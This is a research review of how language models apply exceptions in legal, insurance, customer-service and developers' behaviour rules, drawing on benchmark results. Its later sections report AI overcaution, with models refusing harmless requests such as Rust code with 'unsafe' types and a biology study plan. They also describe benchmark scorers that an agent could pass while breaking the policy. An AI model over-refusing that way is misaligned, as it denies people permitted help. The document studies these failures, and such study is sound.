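Every error in the March tests was a false exclusion, a wrong decision against the applicant or the policyholder. The structure of the rule helps explain why these errors were so common. A, B, C and D can combine in 16 ways, and the applicant qualifies in 13 of them. A reader who knows only the basic requirement, A, wrongly refuses five of those 13 and never wrongly accepts anyone. A reader who overlooks only D wrongly refuses three. A reader who overlooks only C makes one error, accepting a person over 60 on an orbital mission who meets neither A nor D.

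So a model that drops clauses can look strict or lenient, depending on what the clauses do. The first "unless" in the refund rule takes a benefit away, so a model that ignores it pays out too often. Ignoring the first "unless" in the spacecraft law makes the model refuse too often, because that clause helps the applicant.

Simpson and colleagues tried to fix the errors with a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. Wrong refusals fell from 7 to 4, but the model also wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. It accepted people with 499 flight hours or expired medical certificates. It also accepted people on orbital missions whose age exemption no longer applied, although the prompt had warned it about this kind of clause. The prompt seems to have made the model more willing to accept applicants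 but no better at following exception chains. Similarly, the checklists that stopped therapists from adding wrong diagnoses made them miss real depression.

The researchers tested only one such prompt. They planned to try worked examples, self-criticism and a separate decision on each route, but had not done so by July 2026. Their standard prompt also asked for the verdict before the reasoning, so a model that doesn't reason privately before it replies would have had to decide before working through the chain. Asking for the reasoning first might help more than a warning.

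### Twenty harder insurance cases

Once the strongest models had solved all the construction cases, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder ones. The policy deals with defects in building projects as follows:

- It never covers the cost of repairing the defective part.
- It covers damage that the defect causes to other property.
- It does not cover "access damage", which builders cause in order to reach the defect.
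- On projects worth at least £100 million, it does cover access damage.
- That extra cover does not apply to design defects.
- On projects worth at least £500 million, it applies to design defects too.

GPT-5.4 got all 20 cases right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models by these differences.

Three of the four configurations failed the same case, which involved access damage on a £200 million project. According to the answer key, the claim fails because the damage was not also a consequence of the defect, so the extra cover for large projects does not apply. The three configurations missed this exclusion and answered that the policy covered the damage, so the models don't always err on the strict side.

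However, whether the models were wrong is debatable. If builders break a sound wall to reach a faulty beam, the damage to the wall results from the repair, not from the faulty beam. The answer key therefore leaves the extra cover very little to apply to. The policy text given to the models does mention this gap, so they had a fair chance of finding the expected answer. But the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the construction cases, and no insurance professional has validated them.

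GPT-5.4 did no extended reasoning on any of the 20 cases at its default setting and got one wrong. At the "low" setting, it reasoned about every case and got that one right. One case is weak evidence that reasoning helps, but the comparison does show that a setting's name is a poor guide to how much a model reasons.

Earlier versions of the paper reported the reverse, with GPT-5.4 solving only 7 of 11 construction cases at low effort. The researchers withdrew that finding after a repeat gave 11 of 11 and they could not find a saved script that produced the original figure. They deserve credit for reporting this, but the discrepancy is another reason not to put much weight on any single score in the study.

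### Comparing the models with a rule engine

The Aethis engine scored 100% on the 225 scenarios, which was almost guaranteed because the answer key is the set of rules that the engine runs. The score shows that the software executes its rules consistently, but it can't show whether those rules interpret the law correctly.

A comparison on LegalBench is more informative because other people wrote the questions and answers. Simpson and colleagues used nine of its 162 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the facts, and the engine then applied a rule to those facts. The other models answered the questions directly.

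| | Cases | Engine with Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks chosen for their multi-part rules | 99 | 96 | 75 | 88 | 89 |
| Six tasks chosen at random | 850 | 804 | 796 | 791 | 506 |

GPT-5.4's result of 506 is weak evidence of how well it understands law. The prompts included worked examples, and with them it answered "yes" to nearly every question on one task. When the researchers removed the examples from that task, its accuracy rose from 54% to 93%. The engine's lead over the two Claude models on the random tasks is small enough that it could be due to chance.

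The engine clearly outperforms Sonnet 4.6 on the three multi-part tasks, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay, as one would expect if models struggle to combine clauses. But the developers had seen all the test cases for these tasks while refining the hints that go with the engine's rules, and the models working alone received no such hints. The hints could explain some of the engine's 21-case lead over Sonnet 4.6.

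### Exceptions read backwards

A model can also fail by reversing an exception it has identified. Yu and colleagues, whose RuleWeaver benchmark appeared in August 2026, describe a rule under which unpaid fees accrue interest unless a written agreement to hold off collection is in effect. In the test case, the only document was an email promising a draft later. No agreement existed, so interest was due. The model correctly identified that there was no agreement but concluded that its absence stopped the interest.

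The rule is

interest = unpaid AND NOT agreement,

but the model applied it as "unpaid AND agreement". It had found the clause and judged the fact correctly, so a reminder to check for exceptions would not have helped. The result here was a false exclusion. If there had been an agreement, the same misreading would have led the model to charge interest anyway, which is a missed exclusion.

Yu and colleagues present this as one example and do not report how often models reverse exceptions. They tested whether a shorter list of rules helps. MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model, cited 58.5% of the rules it needed when it had 200 to choose from, and 84.8% when the prompt contained only the five relevant ones. The share of cited rules that it applied correctly rose less, from 45.3% to 56.2%.

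These rules are unusually awkward, perhaps more so than any a legislature would pass, and that probably lowers the scores. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro expand each simple rule over five rounds, until the average rule was 71 words long. The model also wrote the scenarios and reference answers, though people inspected them.

### Bankruptcy law and insurance claims

Tests based on real statutes avoid that problem. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, giving them the text of American bankruptcy laws. People who go bankrupt can protect some property from their creditors, such as up to $4,450 of a vehicle's value. They may use either federal exemptions or those of a state, unless the state forbids the federal ones. Which state's law applies depends on where they lived in the 730 days before filing.

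GPT-5 scored 0.88 out of 1 at identifying which sets of exemptions were available in the basic cases, but 0.61 in the advanced ones. No model scored above 0.63 on any advanced task. The reasoning models were nearly perfect with one earlier home and only slightly worse with two, but each scored at least 0.145 lower with four than with three.

The scores don't separate mistakes about the "unless" clause from mistakes about dates, so they are better evidence of trouble with complicated statutes than of trouble with exceptions. Servantez and colleagues also left out provisions that depend on judgement, such as whether a person's belongings are "reasonably necessary". That makes the correct answers more certain, but it removes a difficulty that bankruptcy lawyers regularly face.

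The newest of these tests, *InsClaimBench* (2026), dates from October. It covers 3,780 invented claims on car, property and health insurance, and an appendix gives a general formula for when an exclusion blocks payment:

blocked = e AND k AND v AND NOT z.

Here e means that the excluded fact is present, k that it has the required connection to the loss, v that the exclusion is legally valid, and z that an exception restores cover. Suppose a policy excludes accidents caused by drunk driving, and another car hits a drunk driver's car while it is stopped at a red light. The driver was drunk, so e is true, but the drinking didn't cause the accident, so k is false. A model that checks only e would wrongly reject the claim.

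GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate of the six models on individual rules, judged 95.5% of them correctly, but it judged every rule correctly in only 36.9% of claims. A claim involves about 23 rules on average, so if errors were independent, the model would judge every rule correctly in about 35% of claims (0.955 to the 23rd power).

One rule in the property claims requires deciding whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol got it wrong in 44% of the relevant cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 39% and Qwen3.5 27B in 56%, although the models had the rule's text and the complete claim file. Those rates are close to what guessing yes or no would give, and GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy gives no sign of its errors on this rule.

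It would be useful to know which way the models erred, but the published results don't show this. They also don't show how human claims experts did on this particular rule, so the expected answers may themselves be open to dispute. The experts agreed with 94.0% of the expected answers across all the rules they reviewed. (They supposedly also got every rule right in 92.5% of claims. For both figures to be true, they must have misjudged around 80% of the rules in the few remaining claims, which is hard to believe.)

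*InsClaimBench* also includes pairs of claims in which one changed fact reverses the answer to a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the affected rule correctly in both versions 84.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for rules whose answer stayed the same. In the prescribing cases, models were also less accurate when the correct answer changed.

### Writing the law as a program

If models make mistakes when they combine clauses, one remedy is to have other software combine them, as with the psychiatric decision trees. A model or a person translates the rule into a formal program once, and a computer runs that program on each case.

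People did this by hand long before language models existed. In 1986, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a program in Prolog, a language in which each statement sets out what must be true for a conclusion to follow. In that style, the refund rule takes two statements:

- The shop owes a refund if the item came back within 30 days and the clearance exclusion does not apply.
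- The clearance exclusion applies if the item was on clearance and was not faulty.

Prolog's "not" follows a convention called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. If the order record doesn't mention clearance, the program can't prove that the exclusion applies, so it grants the refund. Language models often make the same assumption about gaps in hospital notes, but in a program the assumption is a known convention that a programmer can change.

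Modern systems often use an SMT solver. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, this is a program that determines whether any set of values would make a formula true. It can therefore prove that a rule has a certain property by showing that there are no counterexamples. To check that nobody with 1,000 flight hours can fail the spacecraft requirement, a programmer would ask the solver to satisfy

D AND NOT ((B AND NOT C) OR D OR A).

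No values of A, B, C and D make this true, so the property holds. The solver also returns the same answer every time, even if the models change.

### Whether the translation is right

A solver applies a bad translation just as reliably as a good one. Suppose someone translating the spacecraft law misplaces the brackets, so that an orbital mission revokes both exemptions:

((B OR D) AND NOT C) OR A.

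The 60-year-old with a licence still qualifies, and so does the 59-year-old if the mission is suborbital, so checking those two applicants would not reveal the mistake. A case such as a 22-year-old with 1,001 hours and no licence on an orbital mission would reveal it, because that applicant should qualify but doesn't under this version. Only two of the 16 combinations give a different answer, and a set of test cases could easily miss both.

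Simpson and colleagues guarantee that their engine executes a rule correctly, but not that anyone found all the relevant text or translated it faithfully. Their main safeguard is a set of test cases written by subject experts. They acknowledge that no independent reviewer has compared the generated rules with authoritative interpretations of the law.

Testing works best when there are plenty of correct answers to test against. Han, Takashima and Wei (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate American tax forms into programs. The best model reached 66% accuracy on its own. When the researchers compared each cell of the form with human-written tax returns and had the system repair its errors, it got every cell right on 51 returns it had not seen. But a tax form breaks the law into numbered boxes whose values can be checked, and most statutes come with nothing similar. The 51 returns may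 also not include the rarest exceptions, which are the ones a translator is most likely to get wrong.

Another option is to compare several translations. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, translate provisions of EU law into formulas, and compared the formulas by the decisions they produce. This is more useful than comparing the text of the formulas, since two formulas can look different and decide every case the same way. A case on which the translations disagree is a good one to show a lawyer. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the translations are right, because models trained on similar text could all misread a clause in the same way.

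A translation can also lose an exclusion before any logic is involved. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), the model first picks out the clauses that seem relevant to the question and then translates them. If it overlooks an exclusion clause, the solver never receives it. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) instead gives the model all the text on one type of cover in a health insurance policy, exclusions included, and asks for a single Prolog rule. But the model has to build the rule from a fixed list of facts about the claim, so it can't express an exclusion that depends on any other fact.

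When a model disagrees with a formal version of a policy, it isn't always clear which is wrong. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on life insurance contracts, one of which had no clause about policy loans. For a scenario about taking out such a loan, the expected answer was "not applicable", though a policyholder might reasonably conclude that the contract doesn't offer loans. The models sometimes found the relevant text but applied a different decision logic, so better reading alone would not have produced agreement.

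### The facts still need a reader

Even a perfect translation needs facts, and a language model usually supplies them. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) uses two model-based agents to extract the facts of a criminal case independently before a solver applies Chinese sentencing law. For some drug offences, the law depends on whether the weight is above 20 grams, which is easy to check once the weight is known. Deciding whether someone was "grossly negligent" is much harder.

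This also weakens the claim that a rule engine protects users from changes in the models. The rules stay fixed, but in the LegalBench comparison the engine relied on Sonnet 4.6 to read the facts. If Sonnet 4.6 changes without notice, the engine may receive different facts and reach a different decision.

The insurance results show why a solver might not improve decisions as much as one would hope. GPT-5.6 Sol judged every rule correctly but got the payment decision wrong in 5.05% of claims, and a solver would correct all of these. In another 48.2% of claims, it misjudged at least one rule but still got the payment decision right. A solver could make some of those decisions wrong, because a strict formula can refuse a valid claim on the strength of one mistaken fact. (The model made its payment decisions in separate requests that did not include the text of the individual rules, so it wasn't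 simply adding up its earlier answers.)

*InsClaimBench* already has the data to measure the net effect. Researchers could apply the experts' formulas to each model's judgements on the individual rules and compare the results with the model's direct decisions. If the formulas did better, insurers would have a good reason to let a solver combine the clauses, but if they did worse, improving how models judge the facts would be the first priority.

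## Company policies and developers' rules for model behaviour

Some written rules govern what the model itself may do. An airline might tell its customer service chatbot never to change a basic economy ticket, and AI developers publish documents on how their models should behave with all users. If a chatbot connected to a booking system misses an exclusion, it can act on the mistake before anyone checks, whereas the same mistake in an insurance test only produces a wrong verdict.

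### Testing agents that serve customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents, which are models that can take actions through other software, in an invented online shop and an invented airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the only final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any facts they needed, such as a price. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), later benchmarks, including τ²-bench and IntellAgent, keep this arrangement.

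In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The agent should refuse, because the policy forbids the change, and suggest cancelling and booking again, which the policy allows. Changing the flight would be a missed exclusion, while refusing to cancel it as well would be a false exclusion.

Checking the records is fast and objective, but an agent can reach the right final state the wrong way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. Refusals are especially hard to assess this way because they leave the records unchanged, whatever the agent's reason for refusing. In τ²-bench, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent must also satisfy written statements about what should happen. Each τ²-bench task requires the agent either to refuse or to make a correct change,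 so scoring the two groups separately would give a measure of missed and false exclusions. The measure would be rough because an agent can also fail the second kind of task by booking the wrong flight.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures in the shop. In about 20, the agent gave wrong information or filled in a detail wrongly, such as choosing the wrong lamp. In seven, it left part of the request undone. Nine were wrong decisions under the policy. In the published example of these, the agent exchanged one item before asking about the rest, although the shop allows only one exchange per order. That mistake involves a procedure, not an exclusion, so missed exclusions can explain at most a quarter of the 36 failures, and probably less.

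Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it relied mostly on common sense about how shops work. With the airline's less predictable rules, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. To find out whether an agent applies written exceptions, a company should therefore test exceptions the agent could not guess.

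The test also measures reliability with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task k times in a row. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds 6 times out of 8 has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. That is poor, though it would have been about 2% if every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks quite reliably.

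Reliability matters more for exclusions than for other rules, because a customer who is refused can try again. If an agent refuses a forbidden refund 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a customer who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting the money.

These scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would change that ticket, because GPT-4o is more than two years old and the scores predate the widespread use of reasoning models.

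### Benchmarks that leave out an exception

*RuleArena* (2024) tests models on real rules, including those for taxes and basketball transactions. It concludes that the models of the time struggled to combine several rules and that irrelevant information distracted them. These conclusions cover rules of every kind, so they can't be used to estimate errors on exceptions.

The tax questions show how easily an exception gets lost. A tax form requires taxpayers to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the benchmark's program for computing the reference answers left out the second half of that instruction. In one case, the subtraction gives −1,090, so the taxpayer should enter 0 and owes $703. The program carried the negative number forward and calculated a refund of $387, so a model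 that followed the form would have been marked wrong. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed a gap between models.

Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks and found another lost exclusion in ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents. One question asks who can accompany Lucy to a grievance meeting at work "other than a colleague and her trade union representative". The stored answer includes the colleague and the representative. That answer is correct for a second question in the dataset, which asks simply who can accompany her.

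Other faults were in the scoring. One workplace task requires an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. When Xiao and Cai sent the scorer replies that reversed the budget decisions, it still gave full credit because the totals were right. Another task allows at most an hour between appointments, but the scorer accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.

PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether models can tell if an agent's actions broke a policy, contains identical questions with opposite answers. These make up 143 of the 11,545 items in the stricter version of its test set, so any model that always gives the same answer to the same question must get at least 61 items wrong, or only about 0.5%.

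The audit also covers OpenExempt, the bankruptcy benchmark. In 33 of 100 cases in one component, the reference answer protects more of an asset than the maximum given in an earlier reference answer. For example, it protects all of an $8,200 car although the stated maximum is $4,450. Xiao and Cai don't say which figure is legally correct, but a model could lose marks for accepting the earlier answer.

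Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks they could inspect and often examined selected cases, so the audit doesn't show how common such faults are. But it shows that after a surprising error on an exception, it is worth checking the rule itself before attributing the error to the model.

### Exceptions in developers' rules

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's specification is called the Model Spec. Its October 2026 revision, which the company describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document in training, partly to generate examples and rank responses.

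Both developers acknowledge that their models may not follow the documents. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

The Model Spec has contained a good example of an exception chain. In the 2025 version, which Mowshowitz examines in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model may not produce restricted content, except that it may transform such content when the user supplies it, for instance by translating it. Prohibited content is a separate category, and the model may not even transform that. The rule is therefore

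refuse = prohibited OR (restricted AND NOT transformation).

Suppose a historian pastes in a page of restricted content from a wartime sabotage manual and asks for an English translation. The exception applies, so refusing would be a missed exclusion. If the page leaves out the quantities and the historian asks the model to fill them in, doing so would add new restricted content, and a model that treated this as part of the translation would make a false exclusion. A model could also overlook the override and translate prohibited content because the user supplied it.

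Anthropic's constitution relies more on broad principles, but it also has a few hard constraints, such as that Claude should never give significant help to someone attempting a bioweapons attack. A rule like this has no exceptions to miss, though a model can still misjudge whether a request falls under it. The constitution also has an exclusion clause that limits its scope to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

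A clearer example from Anthropic comes from outside the constitution. Some Claude models can end a conversation with an abusive user as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect it have failed. As Goa (2026) explains in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, Claude should not do this if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others:

may end the chat = persistent abuse AND redirection failed AND NOT risk of harm.

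If a user insults Claude for an hour and then mentions having taken an overdose, ending the chat would be a missed exclusion. If the user says "this code makes me want to die" and is plainly complaining about the code, treating the remark as a real risk would be a false exclusion. The first mistake could lead to a death, while the second only prolongs the insults, so a developer could reasonably train a model to make the second more often in order to avoid the first.

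### How closely models follow published specifications

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (early 2025), OpenAI said it had begun collecting prompts to test whether its models follow each principle. Outside researchers have run similar tests. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues split three specifications into separate statements, such as "be rationally optimistic", and had GPT-4.1 write situations to test each one. They kept 20 prompts per statement and gave them to 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

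The main measure is whether a developer's model follows the developer's document according to the same model acting as judge:

| Developer | Specification | Statements | Prompts | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 2022 rules for the Sparrow chatbot | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These scores don't rank the developers fairly, because each model faced a different set of rules. A vague rule is easier to satisfy than a precise one, and Google's rules came from a research chatbot that predates the models in the test. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to cover the full range of GPT-4.1's ratings, from poor to good tests of the statement, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

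OpenAI's model rejected about a quarter of its own answers when given the relevant statement. This resembles the earlier finding that models sometimes contradict themselves when they judge their own examples of a concept. The result suggests that a model can apply a supplied rule as a judge after failing to follow it as an assistant.

But the judge can be wrong. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but give only generic safety advice and a disclaimer about their lack of training. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them down for giving specific instructions. Ahmed and colleagues think the models followed the spirit of the rule and its wording was at fault. If so, some models scored low on this statement for behaving sensibly.

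Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where a specification gives poor guidance. They had models write more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

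Twelve models answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. They counted a request as high in disagreement if this figure was at least 1.5.

Next, three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked answers from five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. An answer failed if most of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

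| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

It was more common for all five models to break a rule when their answers differed widely. One failure is unsurprising among such varied answers, but five are more telling because one would expect at least one answer to be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Model Spec is often contradictory or unclear in these cases. That is plausible, although requests that divide models may also be harder.

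The judges' disagreements support the same conclusion. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77% of the answers. On average, they failed about 40% of the answers, and two judges failing answers at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time. Their agreement was therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect.

One dispute was about the exception for transforming a user's own content. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined out of respect for the account. Claude 4 Sonnet rated this a violation because the user had supplied the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it compliant because another passage lets the model push back politely against requests that go against the user's interests. The refusal was a missed exclusion only if Claude's rating was correct. Errors in cases like this can't be counted until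 the two clauses have an order of priority.

Neither study asked the models to state the rules in a separate conversation, so some violations may have occurred because the models didn't know the rules. A researcher could easily test this by asking a model in one conversation whether the Model Spec allows it to rewrite a user's own text, and giving it the great-grandmother's account in another.

### Refusing harmless requests

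Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. Many prohibitions have exceptions for purposes such as education, and over-refusal often happens because the model applies the prohibition without the exception. As with the spacecraft law, missing the clause makes the model too strict.

Some over-refusals involve an inclusion condition instead. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked for Rust code using "unsafe" types. "Unsafe" is a standard technical term in that programming language. The request had nothing to do with breaking into computers, so it needed no exception. The larger models refused the request, while the smaller ones answered it.

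Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute such refusals mainly to a separate filter that Anthropic had added to block biological weapons requests. The model itself may have been able to recognise the request as harmless. When a product refuses, users can't tell whether the model misapplied its rules or a filter blocked the request.

These examples don't give a rate of over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests that divided the twelve models, but no one had marked which of those requests were harmless. Measuring the rate would require matched sets of harmful and harmless requests, scored separately.

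The *ContextAdapt* tests of professional duties, the closest evidence on 2026 models, found few missed or false exclusions. But this may not hold for rules about dangerous information, because developers have stronger reasons to train for caution there than with rules about a client's confidentiality.

### Training models to recall the rules

OpenAI tried to close the gap between knowing a specification and following it with a method called deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in December 2024. It trains a model to recall the relevant rules and reason from them before it answers:

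1. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety rules, and writes out reasoning that refers to those rules before answering.
2. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, but remove the rules from the prompts. The model must now supply them from memory.
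4. In further training, a grader with access to the rules rewards answers that follow them.

The method targets the steps of recalling a clause and recognising that it may be relevant. Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o-series models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. The combination matters because remedies such as the therapists' checklists reduced one kind of error but increased another.

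The o-series results in Zhang and colleagues' study are less reassuring, because o3 refused sensitive requests outright significantly more often than the other models did. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation by Bowman and colleagues, in which o3 blocked the most serious risks but refused more harmless requests. Training a model to reason from a prohibition evidently does not guarantee that it will give the exceptions enough weight.

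Reasoning also did not make two models agree with each other. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 21,953 requests on which o3 and o4-mini differed by at least 3 points on the 0-to-6 scale, compared with 10,160 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Many of these requests have no clear answer in the Model Spec, so the disagreement isn't proof of error. But it is what one would expect if reasoning helps a model apply clear rules but the model still has to improvise when the rules are unclear.

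Later work has examined how deeply the training changes a model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, the version before this training, and uses that attribution to make answers safer without retraining. A habit left over from the base model could explain why a model recalls an exception and still refuses. However, unsafe behaviour covers much more than missed exceptions, and usually means that the model was too permissive rather than too strict.

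A model that reasons from a recalled rule can also give an answer that doesn't follow from it, as in the tramadol case. A developer who finds the right clause in a model's reasoning therefore still has to check that the answer follows.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

No policy covers everything, and people often make exceptions that aren't in the text. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 Americans with 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would process the return, while the models usually refused.

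Each of the ten scenarios had six versions that broke the policy by different amounts. In one scenario, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, and the price ranges from $10.01 to $25. At $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy it. In another, 59.6% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only 9.4% would approve one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused, however small the violation was.

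People refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models in all 60 versions, Claude in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48. Asking models to reason from an ethical theory barely helped. When asked to consider only consequences, GPT-4o argued that spending the extra cent might damage the friend's trust. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

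Training on people's answers worked better:

| Average gap from people's refusal rates (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on written explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues emphasise the value of explanations, but their evidence for it comes only from GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better with plain answers. It also matched people's judgements more closely on scenarios it hadn't trained on than on those it had, which is odd if it was learning how people weigh each case. The researchers tested whether it had mainly learned to say yes more often, and rejected that explanation.

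Whether the models were wrong to refuse depends on the scenario. The flour case is easy, since almost anyone would know that the friend doesn't care about a cent. The shirt case may not need an exception at all, because "original condition" could mean the condition the shirt arrived in. But 79.1% of participants would also pay welfare benefits to a family whose income was a dollar over the limit. A caseworker usually has no authority to do that, and if staff could waive the limit by a dollar, it would soon be higher in practice. The participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the policies, so their answers show what people find reasonable, which is not always what the organisation or the law allows.

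The format also required models to answer yes or no, whereas a good employee might check with someone first. A shopper could text the friend, and a customer service agent could ask a manager. For an agent with no authority to change a policy, "no" is often the safer answer.

These refusals also differ from missed exclusions, because the models applied the written rule correctly and the people departed from it. A test like *τ-bench* would fail an agent for departing from the rule as the people did. If the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights, an agent that changes one for a sympathetic customer leaves the records in the wrong state. A company therefore can't expect an agent to do well on both tests unless it says which exceptions the agent may grant.

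### Explicit rules or trained judgement

Developers disagree about how much a specification should rely on rules. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as arguing that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" if they are to use good judgement in new situations. The torn shirt example supports this argument, because no company can list every reasonable exception in advance, and a model that understands why the policy exists has some basis for recognising an unlisted one.

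The case for rules is that they make a model's behaviour easier to predict and check. A tester can check a precise clause with paired cases, but if a policy says only to treat customers fairly, a refusal may be harsh without clearly breaking the policy. Judgement is also easier to exploit than a rule, because a customer who knows that an agent makes exceptions for hardship can invent a hardship.

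OpenAI gives a further reason in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It says its models should follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, and not act on their own view of what benefits humanity, because a model that may set aside a rule whenever it sees a good reason can also set aside a rule meant to restrain it. This is a strong argument for firm limits on dangerous actions, but it has little bearing on overspending by one cent.

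Anthropic and OpenAI differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Yuval Shany notes that Anthropic's document also contains definitions, ranked priorities and hard constraints (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). OpenAI's October 2026 revision asks models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also drops much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps firm safety boundaries.

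Examples can connect a broad principle to particular cases, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer. A model could get these right without learning which consideration should take precedence when they conflict. The great-grandmother's story would teach it more, because the exception for a user's own text supports rewriting the story, while the passage on pushing back could support declining.

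## Competing explanations of the gap

A model that wrongly refunds a clearance lamp may have overlooked the clause excluding clearance items, lost track of it among other rules, or lacked the information that the lamp was on clearance. Each error leads to the same refund but needs a different remedy. The table lists six explanations and shows where each error would occur in the five steps from a rule's text to its outcome.

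| Explanation | Steps affected | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The usual answer outweighs the clause | Seeing that the clause matters; combining the clauses | More errors when the model favours the usual answer more strongly |
| Stating a rule and applying it are separate abilities | Every step after bringing up the clause | Errors persist when the model has the rule and the facts |
| Small errors multiply | All five | More errors on longer rules, whatever the usual answer is |
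| The deciding fact is missing | Finding the fact | Errors disappear when the case states the fact |
| Instructions crowd one another out | Bringing up the clause; seeing that it matters | More errors when the prompt contains more unrelated rules |
| The test is faulty | None, because the scoring is at fault | Errors disappear when someone corrects the items |

More than one of these can be true, even of a single mistake.

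### The usual answer outweighs the clause

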